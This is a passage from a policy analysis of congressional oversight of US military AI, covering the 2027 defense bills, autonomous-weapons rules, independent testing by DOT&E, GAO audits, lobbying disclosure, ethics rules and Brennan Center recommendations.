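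The deadlines are long compared with Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new models into use. The assessment method is not due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting tool used only by a specialist unit of 400 could go unassessed.

Congress also set no minimum scores. Basumallik and colleagues find this partly understandable, because technical standards written into law can become outdated and are hard to change. But without minimum scores, the Pentagon can meet every deadline with a method that nearly any model would pass.

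Congress may learn little about whether officials are following its instructions, as the committee on advanced AI shows. The Pentagon had to set it up by April 1, 2026, but at the end of June there was no public sign that it existed. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee, and persistent attention of that kind may do more than the legal deadline to get the Pentagon to comply.

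### Two bills for 2027

The Senate committee approved its version of the 2027 defense bill by 18 to 9 in June, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. On July 14 the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up that bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, according to POGO. Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing two versions in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, and no final act appears to have become law by early December.

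The House bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The policy would have to include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an attack. The Senate committee's version is much more detailed. Liang traces most of it to a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

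That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make DOT&E responsible for the testing of every AI weapon the bill covers, however the military buys it and whether or not it is on the office's oversight list. This would close the gap that leaves cheap drones without independent oversight. But the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, Liang reports, and the office might then have to approve most weapons based on paperwork.

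The Senate committee also wants a central record of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The best account of a drone crash often comes from the drone's manufacturer. A shared record would let testers notice, for instance, that three different drones had failed in the same kind of fog.

Other parts of the Coons-Reed bill are weaker than they look:

- The bill would let the under secretary for research and engineering alone approve an autonomous weapon before development, a decision that now takes three senior officials. The same official is responsible for setting up Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board.
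- Each approval would last three years and would also cover "substantially similar" versions. A company that updated its software every week would release about 150 versions in that time. The bill does call for further testing after changes, but leaves much of the detail to DOT&E.
- The bill defines two "levels of human judgment" by how dangerous a failure would be. It does not set out how much more an operator must do at the higher level.
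- The defense secretary could exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if it was safer than supervised alternatives and no defense committee objected within 30 days. The courts might not enforce such an objection, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress generally cannot block executive action without passing a law.

The committee's text is more specific about what operators must be able to do. Liang notes that it uses substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

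Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the committee's limits to the Anthropic dispute. The limits cover the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, but on different terms. The bill would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons only when it is used "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment," which is roughly the Pentagon's existing standard. The Coons-Reed text would ban tracking people in the United States without a warrant, but it exempts activities that follow "applicable provisions of law," and Amodei's complaint was that much of this surveillance is already legal. Anthropic may therefore have helped put the subject on the agenda without getting the limits it wanted.

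Congress pushes the Pentagon to move faster as well as restraining it. The *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*, from the committee's Democrats, lists both faster fielding of new technology and oversight among the bill's aims. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* about the "lagging pace" of buying innovative technology. War on the Rocks, a national security website, judged the House bill especially favorable to industry and found lawmakers worried that the Pentagon was not using the flexible powers it already had.

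The House Armed Services Committee also wants regional test hubs and a central list of test sites, including privately owned ones. These could speed up testing without cutting any trials, provided the government controls the data when a company owns the site.

### Proposals that failed

Few proposals that failed or lost ground in 2025 and 2026 have a clear record of support or opposition from companies.

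| Proposal | Result | Company position |
|---|---|---|
| Military right to repair, 2026 act | Congress removed it from the final text | POGO blames industry lobbyists |
| Mandatory commercial buying, 2026 act | Congress refused | Andreessen Horowitz backed it |
| Ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, 2027 bill | The Senate committee left it out and banned only AI decisions to launch | No clear public position |
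| Stronger limits on domestic surveillance, 2027 bill | The Senate committee chose less specific wording | Anthropic had sought a limit in its own contract |

A right-to-repair measure would have helped troops fix equipment without waiting for the manufacturer. Both the House and the Senate had included a version before negotiators removed it, according to POGO's *Weekly Spotlight* (2025). POGO had campaigned for the measure, so it is not a neutral source, but manufacturers have a financial interest in keeping repair work. The dispute also affects safety because the technical data that helps a mechanic repair a drone can help a tester understand why it failed.

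The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried again in its 2027 bill, which would require contractors to justify restrictions on technical data and let troops make their own repairs in urgent conditions. It would also restrict payments to shareholders by contractors that do not submit a plan to expand production. The committee wants to buy weapons faster, but it can evidently still impose terms that suppliers have reason to dislike.

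### What auditors can trace

GAO found in September 2025 that the Pentagon could not fully track its use of other transaction agreements. Toh and Ayoub cite GAO figures showing that spending through these agreements grew about tenfold between 2016 and 2024. Tracking is difficult partly because about half of the agreements go to consortia, which are groups of companies that bid together. GAO concluded that Congress and taxpayers have trouble seeing which consortia win awards and how much the Pentagon invests in each kind of technology.

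Public records do not always list every member of a consortium or show how the members divide the money. If a drone built by several companies misidentified a vehicle, an outsider might not be able to tell which company wrote the recognition software, or whether other drones use the same software.

Auditors also need a standard to judge against. In 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general found that TransDigm, a maker of spare parts, had avoided giving certified cost data on 95% of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and had made $20.8 million in excess profit. The inspector general could not give a similar verdict on the Army's headset in 2022, because officials had never defined how many soldiers had to find it acceptable.

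GAO's June review of DOT&E is the closest thing to an audit of AI testing in 2026, but it covered the office's ability to oversee weapons in general, not how well any AI model had performed. GAO can point out a shortage of testers but cannot hire any, and the Pentagon can leave its recommendations unused for years. POGO asked Congress to use the 2027 act to address long-outstanding GAO recommendations.

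### Lobbying reports and ethics rules

Companies that lobby must report how much they spend and which issues they raise. According to Toh and Ayoub, Palantir spent about twice as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2020, and Anduril about three times as much, while Lockheed Martin and RTX spent slightly less. But a company can list a defense bill in its report without disclosing what it asked for.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act also exempts testimony to Congress, as well as articles, speeches and other material that a company gives to the public. Sankar's essay and podcasts by investors can therefore influence officials without appearing in a report. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that in summer 2026 Anduril posted a video combining quotations from Roosevelt, Kennedy and Reagan with clips of its weapons. Such material is public, but lobbying reports leave out its cost, so their totals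 understate how much a company spends on persuasion.

Campaign money is easier to trace, because political committees must name their donors. Leading the Future, a political fund that AI investors and companies created in August 2025, opposes candidates "looking to slow down AI deployment." Its backers include Marc Andreessen, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Toh and Ayoub compare it to a cryptocurrency fund that spent heavily in 2024 against two members of Congress who favored stricter rules for that industry. Public filings can show which candidates such a fund opposes, but not which lawmakers drop a proposal to avoid being targeted.

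Officials who come from industry face conflict-of-interest rules. Michael Obadal, the former Anduril manager who became undersecretary of the Army, promised to stay out of most matters affecting Anduril's finances and to give up his remaining stock. That removes his most direct reason to favor the company, but he still oversees the Army's strategy for buying weapons.

These rules are harder to apply to advisers. The Army says the technology executives it made reserve officers, including Sankar, will not take part in its contracts with companies. But they will still help guide its AI strategy and advise soldiers on using the technology, which could increase demand for their employers' products. Andreessen advised the Trump administration on candidates for defense and intelligence posts, a role that could shape policy for years without involving a contract.

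Other rules cover officials who leave for industry. A 2017 law bars retired generals and admirals from lobbying the Pentagon for one or two years, depending on their rank. But a retired general can still write an opinion article supporting the kind of weapon a new employer makes.

The government can also have a financial interest, because the Pentagon now buys ownership stakes in some companies. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, describes a Senate proposal for limits on these stakes, an oversight board and briefings to Congress. An official who owns stock can sell it or step aside, but if the Pentagon itself owns part of a drone maker, everyone who evaluates the company's drones for the Pentagon works for one of its investors.

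### Journalists and campaign groups

Journalists have published some of the few figures on how well military AI works. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in nearly perfect conditions and 30% of the time in snow. Soldiers were right 84% of the time. The software may have improved since then, but the Pentagon has not published comparable figures.

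Reporting can also pressure a company into disclosing more. Anduril published its own account of several failures after the press revealed its failed tests, but journalists had no power to make it disclose a failure rate.

The public record is also incomplete. Toh and Ayoub found that between 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon removed contracts for drone and satellite surveillance from public databases. Classified contracts never appear there, and entries for software bought through a reseller may not name the company that made it. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, exempts trade secrets, so a reporter may know that the Army bought a targeting tool but not be able to find out how it works.

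Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that Human Rights Watch helped found, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. It has had little success in changing American policy, which still favors voluntary commitments.

A treaty would need support from two-thirds of the Senate, where even the bill with the most detailed limits opens with a promise to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Groups that ask for narrower rules may have a better chance. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October 2026, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to add safeguards to the 2027 defense act rather than ban a class of weapons.

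### What the Brennan Center recommends

In a March 2026 study for the Brennan Center, Toh and Ayoub make recommendations to the White House, the Pentagon and Congress. They want the White House to strengthen the Biden administration's 2024 rules on AI in national security, which do not cover autonomous weapons. Agencies would have to support their risk assessments with evidence, limit any waiver to one year and publish unclassified summaries of their riskiest systems. Toh and Ayoub also ask the Pentagon to expand DOT&E and to negotiate for the data it needs to check commercial AI.

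They ask Congress for broader changes, including a legal definition of "appropriate" human judgment, limits on urgent waivers, new privacy laws, and technical experts to advise lawmakers who now rely heavily on industry. They also want a commission to study whether the military should have its own AI models instead of adapting commercial ones.

The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires contractors to certify their costs on some large contracts that lack competition. Toh and Ayoub want to lower the threshold for this requirement from $10 million to $750,000. Critics say this kind of paperwork delays contracts and discourages new companies, and the cost of complying does weigh more heavily on small contracts. If preparing the data cost $100,000, that would be 10% of a $1 million contract but only 0.1% of a $100 million one.

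Toh and Ayoub reply that the law requires only information a business would normally keep, that contractors can charge the government for the work, and that nontraditional contractors are already exempt. Those answers are convincing for an established supplier, but less so for a start-up that would have to hire its first accountant for government contracts before the government reimbursed it. Cost data has little to do with whether a drone hits the right vehicle, so Congress could reject this proposal and still adopt the ones on testing.

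The objection is much weaker for testing itself, since an independent test can help a start-up win buyers' trust. Looser rules can also favor established firms. Toh and Ayoub report that industry leaders have urged the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify for themselves that their software has been tested enough. A new company would find it harder to qualify as mature. Toh and Ayoub compare the idea to the aviation regulator's decision to let Boeing oversee some of its own safety work, which experts believe contributed to two fatal crashes.

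Many of the recommendations do not need a new law:

| Recommendation | Who could adopt it | New law? |
|---|---|---|
| Require evidence in AI risk assessments and limit waivers to a year | The president | No |
| Expand DOT&E and publish its reports | The defense secretary | No, but Congress must provide the money |
| Negotiate access to suppliers' data | Pentagon contracting officials | No |
| Put time limits on waivers of Directive 3000.09 | The defense secretary, in the current rewrite | No |
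| Review how the Pentagon protects privacy and civil rights when it uses AI | GAO, if committee leaders ask | No |
| Define "appropriate" human judgment in law | Congress | Yes |
| Lower the threshold for cost data | Congress | Yes |
| Stop agencies from buying personal data that the law otherwise protects | Congress | Yes |

Most of the changes that don't require a new law depend on officials who have been doing the opposite. Hegseth, for example, would have to lift his own limit on DOT&E's staff. The GAO review is an exception, since the leaders of the armed services committees could request it without a vote or Hegseth's approval, though GAO would still need the Pentagon to provide the records.
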